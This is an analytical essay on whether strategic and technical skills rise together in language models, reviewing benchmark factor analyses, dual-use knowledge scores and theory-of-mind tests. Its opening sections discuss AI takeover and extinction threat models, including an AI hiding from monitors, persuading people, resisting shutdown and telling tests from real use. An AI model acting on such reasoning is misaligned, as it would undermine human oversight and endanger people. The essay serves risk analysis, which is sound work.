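# Do strategic and technical competence come together in general-purpose language models?

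## What are strategic and technical competence, and why does it matter whether they come together?

A single general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can answer chemistry questions, write software, draft letters of condolence and advise on pay negotiations. Researchers who work on AI risk disagree about how much that breadth matters. A model asked to design a molecule needs technical competence in chemistry, such as knowing which atoms will bond, which reactions lead to the product, and what will make it fall apart. A model trying to get people to make the molecule needs strategic competence, such as knowing who runs a suitable laboratory, what that person would believe, how to pay them, and whether anyone is reading the model's messages.

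### The parts of each competence

Technical competence is knowledge and skill in science, mathematics, programming and engineering, including the parts that people could use to cause harm. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or bad ends. Virology can help people make vaccines or biological weapons, and finding software flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or to break in.

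*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, divides strategic competence into three parts. The first is accurate prediction of the world, especially of individual people and groups. The second is social skill, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building. The third is planning and gathering resources over years, by an agent that can change its plans as circumstances change. The writer gives chief executives, military officers and statesmen as examples of people with a lot of strategic competence. The writer also makes strategic capacity depend on circumstances, so an agent on somebody's laptop with no money has next to none, however clever it is. That makes sense for predicting who would win a struggle, but for comparing models it is better to count skill and leave out resources, because a budget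 isn't something a model has learned.

The list leaves out what a system knows about itself, which other writers treat as central. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) uses the term strategic awareness. An agent has it when the model of the world it plans with is good enough to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

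Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, defined a narrower concept, situational awareness. A model has it if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. In their example of the last condition, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia, reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, and doesn't look for the medicine until he realises that he may be Brad Pitt. A language model could likewise know every paper on safety tests without connecting them to itself. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is a part of situational awareness that experimenters can measure.

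Lists of dangerous capabilities mix the two kinds of competence. The list in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) includes technical capabilities, such as cyber-offence and building new AI systems, and strategic ones, such as persuasion, political strategy and situational awareness. It also includes weapons acquisition, which involves both kinds. This covers building new weapons, which is technical, and gaining access to existing ones, which may depend more on dealing with people than on technical knowledge.

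### Does a dangerous system need both?

It matters whether strategic and technical competence come together because an AI system acting alone might need both to cause a catastrophe. If so, a system that lacks either one is safer, at least against that danger, however strong it is in the other, and we can measure how many real systems lack one. The argument covers only systems that act alone, because people can supply the competence a system lacks. For example, a terrorist cell that already has plans, money and a hiding place needs a model only for the chemistry.

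The most concrete support comes from a study at RAND, an American research organisation, which Michael Vermeer described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three examined only whether an AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would try. Firing the world's entire nuclear stockpile, more than 12,000 warheads, would most likely leave survivors. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Extinction through climate change would take a few hundred megatons of industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and, as in the molecule case, the AI would have to organise their production, here while evading international monitors.

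Vermeer's team concluded that an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail unless the AI had four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide for long enough and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without human support. Hiding and persuading are strategic skills, while running chemical plants after society has collapsed takes engineering, among other skills. But the team considered only extinction, and a smaller disaster might require much less.

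Carlsmith's argument fits less neatly on the same side, because he requires strategic awareness but treats technical skill as one option among several. The systems that worry him combine advanced capabilities, planning in pursuit of objectives, and strategic awareness. By advanced capabilities he means outperforming the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy, and persuasion. A system that was better than any politician at political strategy but mediocre at chemistry would meet that condition.

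Others deny that a system needs much technical skill of its own. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of an AI that is bad at Rubik's Cubes but can pay or persuade people who are good at them. The writer expects existential risk to arrive soon after the first agents with human-level strategic ability, and not before them. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, argued that an AI with control over people could have them kill one another with low technology, as historical genocides demonstrate, and would have no reason to hurry. But this argument assumes the AI already has control, and the difficult part is explaining how it would get control without, say, superior hacking. A commenter under the LessWrong post doubted that good strategy would give an AI a large advantage at first, since its human opponents would have AI tools too.

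The two competences also may not need to be in one system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, and it allows for scenarios with one system or many. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with four programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another breaks them into sub-tasks. Together the programs plan strategically, though none of them does so alone. If competences can combine in this way, it is less reassuring that each model lacks one of them.

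*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the more radical objection that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when automated selection of what they read online distorts their view of the world. This can happen without any strategically competent agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes such passive cases from active ones, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. It says that a system would need a range of advanced capabilities for the active cases, and that experts disagree on which combination and at what level.

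### What "come together" can mean

Somebody who says that the two competences come together in language models may be making any of three claims:

- that today's general-purpose models tend to have both;
- that the two come bundled, meaning that models have both although nobody aimed at the combination;
- that nobody could build a system with one and not the other.

Abilities that usually occur together can also occur separately, though it is easy to infer one from the other. Most people who can read can also write, because schools teach both, but plenty of people can read a script they cannot write.

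Each claim needs different evidence. Test scores can show that models have both competences, but only examining how and why developers train models can show whether anyone intended the combination. A single system with strong technical skill and no grasp of people would refute the claim that the two must come together, at least for that system's field and level of skill.

The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for marking the answers. Researchers can give the same benchmark to many models and compare the results. To find out whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, they often compute a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly the two benchmarks rank the models. Here are invented scores for five invented models on a chemistry test and a negotiation test.

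| Model | Chemistry score | Chemistry rank | Negotiation score | Negotiation rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 1 | 63 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 74 | 2 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 66 | 3 | 58 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 52 | 4 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 35 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's coefficient, the usual version, uses only the ranks. With $n$ models and a difference in rank $d$ for each of them,

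$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. A value of 0.8 is therefore high, but with only five models, a value of 0.8 or more would turn up one time in fifteen even if the negotiation order were pure chance. The correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If every negotiation score were halved, it would not change, though all five models might then be very poor negotiators. With many tests instead of two, statisticians can also calculate a general factor, a single score per model that accounts for much of the variation across all the tests.

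### Where the combination could come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples or tasks, often guided by human ratings of its answers. A model can learn both chemistry and persuasion in pretraining without anyone deciding that it should, because the text includes chemistry papers, sales manuals, novels and diplomatic history, and training tends to instil whatever helps to predict the next word.

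Berglund and colleagues point out that pretraining data also includes papers, textbooks and code about language models, which could teach a model how developers train and test its kind. They tested whether models can act on facts they have only read. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked the models to respond as Pangolin without having shown them any examples of its responses. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, failed when trained on a single description of each chatbot. It began to succeed when trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Acting on a fact about a fictitious chatbot still falls short of knowing that one is a chatbot, and the team judged that models of GPT-3's level had weak situational awareness at best.

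Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that plan with strategic awareness. The first, to which he gives the most weight, is that such systems are useful, so people will pay for them. The second is that they may be the most efficient systems to build with the available methods. He notes, for example, that training on large collections of internet text seems ill-suited to keeping a model ignorant of its own situation. The third is that strategic awareness may arise as a by-product of sophistication, for instance when a system infers strategically important facts from material that looked harmless. If he is right about usefulness, models may end up with both competences because their makers wanted both. The combination would then be common even if neither competence produces the other.

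He is also wary of concluding that an ability is necessary for a task because it is useful. His impression is that claims that AI must use the same abilities as humans to do a task have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of his day had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected automated driving to require it. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* describes a similar, speculative case, in which an AI that improved itself through very fast AI research would learn almost everything about humans without live contact with them, and so might never reach superhuman strategy. The writer considers this possible but not plausible.

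Before general-purpose language models were in wide use, researchers disagreed about whether advanced AI would be one general system or many narrow ones. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that AI would reach general ability as a large collection of services, each focused on a task, and that general agents had no natural role in getting there. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, contrasted this task-based approach with a generalisation-based one, in which a system learns broad skills and applies them to tasks it has had little or no training on. He doubted that the task-based approach would scale as far as Drexler thought. A chief executive's decisions about hiring and direction, he argued, depend on so much context that nobody could gather enough data to train for them directly, so a system good at the job would have to learn its skills elsewhere. He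 saw early signs of such generalisation in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Technical and strategic skill could arrive as separate products under Drexler's account, while Ngo's account makes it likely that one system would have both. Drexler's services could still have broad knowledge, however, as long as their tasks were narrow. He argued that a translation program could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering while using it only to translate.

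## Do scores on different technical tests rise and fall together?

If Ngo was right that one system can learn broad skills and apply them to new tasks, a language model that does well on a physics exam should tend to do well on programming and mathematics too. Researchers generally find that it does. They disagree about how strong the tendency is, whether it has weakened since 2024 and how to interpret it. Much of the disagreement comes from their choice of models and tests.

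### From a table of scores to a single number

A rank correlation compares two tests, and a set of 17 tests has 136 pairs. Researchers often condense this many comparisons with principal component analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They standardise each column by subtracting the test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, so that tests with widely spread scores don't count for more than others. They then compute the correlation matrix, a grid of the correlations between every pair of tests. These are usually Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves rather than their ranks. Then they find the first component, which is the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. The second component is the weighted sum on which the models differ most after subtracting the variation explained by the first,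 and so on.

The five invented models with chemistry and negotiation scores average 62.6 in chemistry, with a standard deviation of 14.9, so model A's score of 81 becomes 1.24 when standardised. Its standardised negotiation score is 0.75. When two tests correlate positively, the first component always weights them equally, so here we can add the two standardised scores. Models A and B come out almost level, at 1.98 and 1.96, followed by C at 0.65, D at −2.03 and E at −2.58. This order is sensible, but the totals don't show that A is better at chemistry and B at negotiation.

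Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so $k$ tests have a total variance of $k$. The variance explained by the first component is its share of that total. The share is easy to work out if every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of the tests is then $k$ variances of 1 plus $k(k-1)$ covariances of $r$. Components use weights whose squares add up to 1, which means dividing by $k$, and that leaves $1+(k-1)r$. As a share of the total,

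$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

For 17 tests that all correlate at 0.73, the first component explains $(1 + 16 \times 0.73)/17$, or about 75%, of the variation in scores, and each of the other 16 explains only 1.6%. Even so, a correlation of 0.73 between two tests means that scores on one account for only about 53% (0.73 squared) of the variation in the other. A model can therefore be noticeably better at one technical field than at another and still fit the pattern.

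Factor analysis is a related method that splits each test score into a part shared with the other tests and a part specific to that test, which includes measurement error. With one factor, a test's loading is its correlation with that factor. If the tests are related only through the factor, the correlation between any two should equal the product of their loadings. Fit statistics measure how far the observed correlations differ from these products.

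Even a table of random numbers has a first component, and in a small table it can look large. The usual check is parallel analysis, which generates many random tables of the same shape, or shuffles each column of the real one, and keeps a component only if it is larger than nearly all of its random counterparts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with 10,000 shuffled tables for 19 models and five tests. It kept the first component, which had a variance of 4.50, because 95% of the shuffled tables stayed below 2.06. It dropped the second, which had a variance of 0.35, below the corresponding threshold of 1.48. A cruder rule keeps every component with a variance above 1. For nine models and six tests, that rule would have kept a second component of 1.49, although shuffled tables reached 1.92.

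### One factor or several?

Early studies disagreed about whether one factor was enough to explain the scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word (31%), and reasoning (17%).

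The fit was poor, as expected with almost as many tasks as models. The three factors scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, gave a similar grouping, so the factors may still be real. They also overlapped, with comprehension and reasoning correlating at 0.51. In this small sample, models with instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions) tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on the language-modelling factor (−0.50).

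Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. Many models there are near-copies of each other, and counting them all would exaggerate the sample size. Ilić and Gignac therefore discarded models with nearly the same scores or nearly the same name and size, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests showed a general factor and a smaller one for specialised knowledge and reading. Keeping 1,599 or 2,415 models barely changed the results. Krakauer puts the general factor's share at about 66% of the variance. In people, the general factor accounts for 40% to 50%.

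Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models, which developers have pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. They found an even larger first component, which explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three components together explained about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning, because mathematics and coding tests weighed heavily in it, and the third as programming. Programming may have shown up separately because the sample included models trained specially on code, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. The researchers also used the components to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks in several steps instead of answering questions. Data from models weaker than GPT-3.5 was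 enough for a precise prediction, and programming ability contributed most to it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran this calculation to find out whether tests of AI safety measure anything apart from general ability. On 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, common sense, reasoning and mathematics, the first component explained 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models. The average correlation between tests for the chat models was 0.675, from which the formula above gives 70.2%, close to the measured 70.8%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that are meant to measure much the same thing.

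### Newer models and harder tests

Most of the models in those studies are now old, and newer tests have replaced many of the tests used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared 17 benchmarks using scores for models up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. (Epoch's notes on the method give 15 benchmarks and swap the two medians, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

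Epoch warns that its figures depend on few observations, with some pairs of benchmarks having only five models in common. The range of release dates also matters a lot. The time-horizon measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly any test would put models that far apart in the same order, so benchmarks that cover a wide range of dates correlate highly with each other for that reason alone. This effect is much weaker for a fiction-reading benchmark that covers only models from December 2024 onwards.

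By the formula, correlations of 0.73 should give a first component that explains about 75% of the variance. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from around the launch of Google's Gemini 3, reports a first component that explains only about half. The two analyses cover different material. The component analysis uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it includes tasks that are less like exams, such as operating a computer, interpreting video and playing a factory-building game. It also fills in missing scores with a reasonable guess based on the five most similar models. All the benchmarks have positive weights in the first component, and the largest weights are for GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), a coding test and a mathematics competition.

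The second component was borderline by parallel analysis, so it may be partly noise. It gives positive weight to tests of carrying out tasks on a computer and negative weight to video, visual reasoning and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The post's writer takes this as a sign that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and that this did not also produce exceptional mathematics, though the evidence is weak. If the component is real, a developer's priorities can raise some technical abilities relative to others, but only a little, because the shared component is so much larger.

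*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence for a single factor. It analyzes the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, each with scores for more than 100 models. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. If nothing else connects the tests, any two of them should correlate at about 0.58 (0.76 squared) or higher.

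They also gave 10 models three tests that psychologists use on people: solving visual pattern puzzles, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on the image version of the pattern puzzles had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). With 10 models this could be luck, but it suggests that a general factor may be strong partly because of which tests were chosen, and that scores on an unfamiliar kind of test may not correlate with the others.

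### Summarising a model in one number, or four

Epoch's best-known product takes the single factor for granted. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. Each AI model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

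$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores climb as capability increases.

The equation has only one number for a model's ability, so it cannot describe a model that is strong in chemistry and weak in programming. Because the index assumes that abilities go together, the evidence for that has to come from how well one number reproduces the real scores. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software bugs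 and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general one. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160, but weaker in the rest of its work. Epoch also warns that highly specialised models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field.

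In September 2026, analysts outside Epoch replaced the single number with four. They also put people into the table, from average adults to committees of experts, because one scale can't hold both people and models. Most people find ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, whereas many models show the opposite pattern. The four axes that came out were:

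- abstract puzzle-solving;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning;
- long tasks that a model carries out step by step, including software engineering;
- older question-and-answer tests.

This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. It puts science and software work on different axes, which suggests that technical competence isn't a single ability, though models can still be high on both.

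Only 6% of the table had scores in it, about six for each model or group of people. Many arrangements of axes fitted that data equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation ended with two different sets of axes. The runs all agreed only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the one before. The assumption about releases is sensible for forecasting, but it is less helpful for finding out whether abilities rise together, because it builds some joint improvement into the answer. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed even under both assumptions. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that one number is enough, but little reason to believe that these four axes are the right ones.

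### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew until early 2024 and has shrunk since, as developers began to specialise. His full table covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the cells filled. For comparisons over time he used only four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (writing short programs). He split the models into four periods and analysed each period separately.

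| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The first component's share of the variance falls sharply, from 92% to 64%, but the 64% is unreliable because it comes from only four models. Once we subtract the averages, four rows of scores can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. Krakauer says that the table is too small for parallel analysis and that the apparent second factor is a description, not a confirmed result.

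The drop between the two middle periods is better supported. On five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, the first component fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period, and both values were far larger than chance would produce. This drop came before reasoning models, so they can't have caused it. Krakauer attributes it to developers taking different approaches, such as fine-tuning for code and letting models use tools.

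The difference between the two periods may simply reflect their lengths. The earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, and models released over a longer period differ more in overall quality, which raises every correlation. Krakauer dismisses the effect of time on the grounds that each period spans only a few months, but MATH scores rose by about 34 percentage points a year over his whole sample, so 13 months is long enough to matter.

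He found a similar pattern when he corrected for time across all the models. He fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each score lay above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance in the five benchmarks then fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. So models that score well for their release date on one test tend to do so on the others. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, because it removes the least interesting reason why scores rise together, which is that newer models tend to do better on every test.

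Krakauer's claim that specialisation lies hidden beneath the general factor is weaker than it looks. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as a trade-off between abilities. But removing the component itself pushes the correlations below zero. Because it weights the five tests about equally, each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero, so a model above its average on one test must be below it on others. If the remainders are of similar size, the average correlation will be about −1/4 even without a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate skills.

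Haznitrama and colleagues did their study well into the era of reasoning models, with many more models than Krakauer had, and still found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. This is further evidence that the general factor hasn't split, though it may have weakened from its peak.

### How much of it is size?

Model size can make scores on different tests rise and fall together even after correcting for release date. Larger models, trained with more computing power, do better at almost everything, so a table that mixes small models with very large ones will show a strong general factor even if the abilities have nothing else in common.

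Earlier studies found that these shared factors tend to rise with the scale of a model or its training. Burnell and colleagues found that all three of their factors correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

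Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, takes the argument furthest. Construct validity is whether a test measures what people say it measures. Kearns argues that the methods psychologists use to check it in people go wrong when researchers apply them unchanged to language models. Human intelligence has no equivalent of the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, so a factor analysis that leaves out size will tend to produce a factor that reflects size, which researchers can mistake for general ability. Using results from a public leaderboard, he fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, with some allowance for error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis by measures that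 penalise needless complexity. It also predicted results on held-back tests more accurately than methods based on scaling laws alone.

This is a single thesis on one leaderboard, and a better fit doesn't prove that its abilities are the real ones. But it changes how to interpret the high percentages. They show that models which do well on one technical test usually do well on others, and that much of the difference between strong and weak models is a difference in scale. They are weaker evidence about whether two models of the same size will have the same strengths. They also can't show whether the pattern comes from one underlying ability or merely from a common way of building models.

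### Where dangerous knowledge falls

The four-axis analysis suggests that dual-use knowledge, such as facts that help someone make a weapon, doesn't stand apart from the knowledge tested in ordinary science exams. The analysis includes parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions helped define the axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning, which also includes GPQA's science questions and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

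This is unsurprising, because the chemistry needed to make a nerve agent is mostly textbook chemistry, and a model that has learned the textbooks can answer both kinds of question. The best models now score well above human specialists on these tests. On the WMDP chemistry questions the top score was 81%, against 43% for people with doctorates in the field, and on the biology questions it was 88% against 61%. These comparisons overstate the danger, because a multiple-choice test over a whole field rewards broad recall, while a chemist with a doctorate knows one area of chemistry very well. The questions also don't test whether a model could help anyone in a laboratory.

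Finding software flaws is also dual-use, but scores on it probably don't group with science scores. In the four-axis analysis, software engineering groups with long step-by-step tasks instead of science, and Ruan and colleagues found a programming component separate from general ability. Epoch builds its cybersecurity index largely from benchmarks that are not in its general index. So each kind of dangerous knowledge probably goes with its neighbouring technical field, rather than all of it forming one block. Either way, the more technically capable a general-purpose model is, the more dual-use knowledge it is likely to have.

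### What the tests leave out

Nearly all the tests in these studies concern knowledge, mathematics, programming or reasoning puzzles. In most of the studies, the tests closest to strategic competence are those of common sense about everyday life. In HellaSwag, which several of the studies use, the model reads a description of a scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and picks the most plausible of four continuations. This takes some idea of how people and dogs behave, but no skill at persuading, bargaining or telling what somebody wants to hide.

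In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, two tasks that involve judging people's words loaded on different factors. Deciding whether an online comment is toxic loaded on reasoning, and deciding whether a film review is favourable loaded on comprehension. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their general component and Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. That is a little below the average correlation between two ordinary ability tests. Winning votes is a kind of social success, but a model can do it simply by answering correctly.

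We can't learn whether social skill belongs to a general factor if the factor was calculated without any social tests. Adding one or two would not be enough if researchers then reported only the percentage of variance the factor explains. Suppose they added a negotiation test to the 17 tests that correlate at 0.73, and it correlated with none of them. The first component would explain 12.68 out of a total variance of 18, or 70% instead of 75%. It would still look like a dominant general factor, although the models with the best science scores would negotiate no better, on average, than those with the worst.

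## Do social skills rise with technical skill?

Social skills mostly rise with technical skill, at least among models that differ widely in overall ability. Language models that score well on science exams also tend to work out what the characters in a story believe and to win games that depend on talking. The link is weaker among the strongest models, and it may not exist for some skills, such as haggling. There is less evidence than for technical tests, because few studies give the same models both kinds of test, and the most thorough one covers only ten models.

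### Inferring what other people believe

Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want, know and intend, is the social skill that researchers have tested most. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task. In the classic version, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, and Anne moves it while she is away. When Sally comes back, the psychologist asks the child where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to understand that Sally still believes the object is where she left it, rather than name the new place that only the child and Anne know about.

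In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models, because GPT-4 did well on false-belief tasks. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test, written for adults. The reader marks 20 statements about each of seven short stories as true or false. Ten of the 20 test recall of facts about the characters. The other ten concern what the characters think or feel. These nest states of mind up to six levels deep, counting the reader's own as the first, so "I think that you believe that she knows" is a third-order statement.

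Five models took the test, and so did 29,259 British adults, each of whom judged one statement. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Parameters | Tuned to follow instructions | Correct on states of mind | Correct on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 35 billion | No | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 52% | 63% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | No | 59% | 60% |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | Yes | 84% | 94% |
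| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Yes | 89% | 94% |
| Adults | | | 90% | 98% |

Street and colleagues concluded that larger models have more theory of mind. Their data support this only loosely, since PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same size and pretraining, yet PaLM scored 59% and the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM scored 84%. They suggest that a model needs both enough parameters and the right fine-tuning, and say that testing this would require more models.

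The last column shows that the models rank in almost the same order on plain facts as on states of mind. Much of the score may therefore reflect how well a model follows a story and an instruction. This is good evidence that theory of mind improves with general language ability, but it does little to show that theory of mind is a separate skill growing at the same rate.

The comparison with adults is fair, and may even slightly disadvantage the models. The researchers scored people by the majority's answer to each statement, and a majority is usually right more often than a typical member of it. Their claim that GPT-4 beats adults on sixth-order statements, by 93% to 82%, is weaker because their statistical test found no significant difference.

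The main objection to all such results is that models can fail when the wording of a task changes slightly. In 2023 Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied to Kosinski by making minor changes to the tasks, and performance fell. Suppose, for example, the story adds that both hiding places are made of glass. Sally can now see the object, so she will look in the new place. A model that has learned the pattern of the puzzle from the many copies on the internet, but not how seeing affects belief, will still pick the old one.

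Street and colleagues partly addressed this objection. They wrote all the stories by hand and left them out of their paper so that the stories could not appear in any model's training data. They also swapped the order of "true" and "false" in the question. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when that word came first and 47% when it came second. GPT-3.5 shifted in the same way, but the answers of the better models, GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, barely changed. However, swapping two words in the question is a much weaker test than changing what Sally can see.

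Those models are all old now, and none of them is a reasoning model. More recent scores suggest that reasoning training helps less with theory of mind than with science. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) collects scores for ten models on two theory-of-mind tests, ToMBench and FANToM, and two knowledge tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam questions). GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, scores 80% on GPQA, against 52% for the older GPT-4o. On ToMBench it scores 78% to GPT-4o's 79%, and on FANToM 52% to 58%. This is one pair of models, and they differ in other ways too, but if the two skills always rose together, we would expect the 28-point gain on GPQA to come with some gain in theory of mind.

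Social and technical scores rise together across all ten models, but how closely depends on the social test. The rank correlation with MMLU-Pro, calculated from the published scores, is 0.83 for ToMBench and 0.58 for FANToM, although both tests supposedly measure the same social ability.

### Ten models play 22 games

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can tell what people think, but strategic competence also includes using that understanding, for instance to hide something or win somebody over. He and colleagues built SocialGym, a collection of 22 games for two to six players, to measure this. The rules decide who wins, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

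They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and seven open models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Every model played every game in every role against the others, for a total of 4,588 matches. They calculated Elo ratings, which are used in chess, from the 18 games that are mainly competitive. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating, 1122, and Qwen3-1.7B the lowest, 922. This 200-point gap predicts that GPT-5-mini would win about 76% of matches between the two, counting a tie as half a win.

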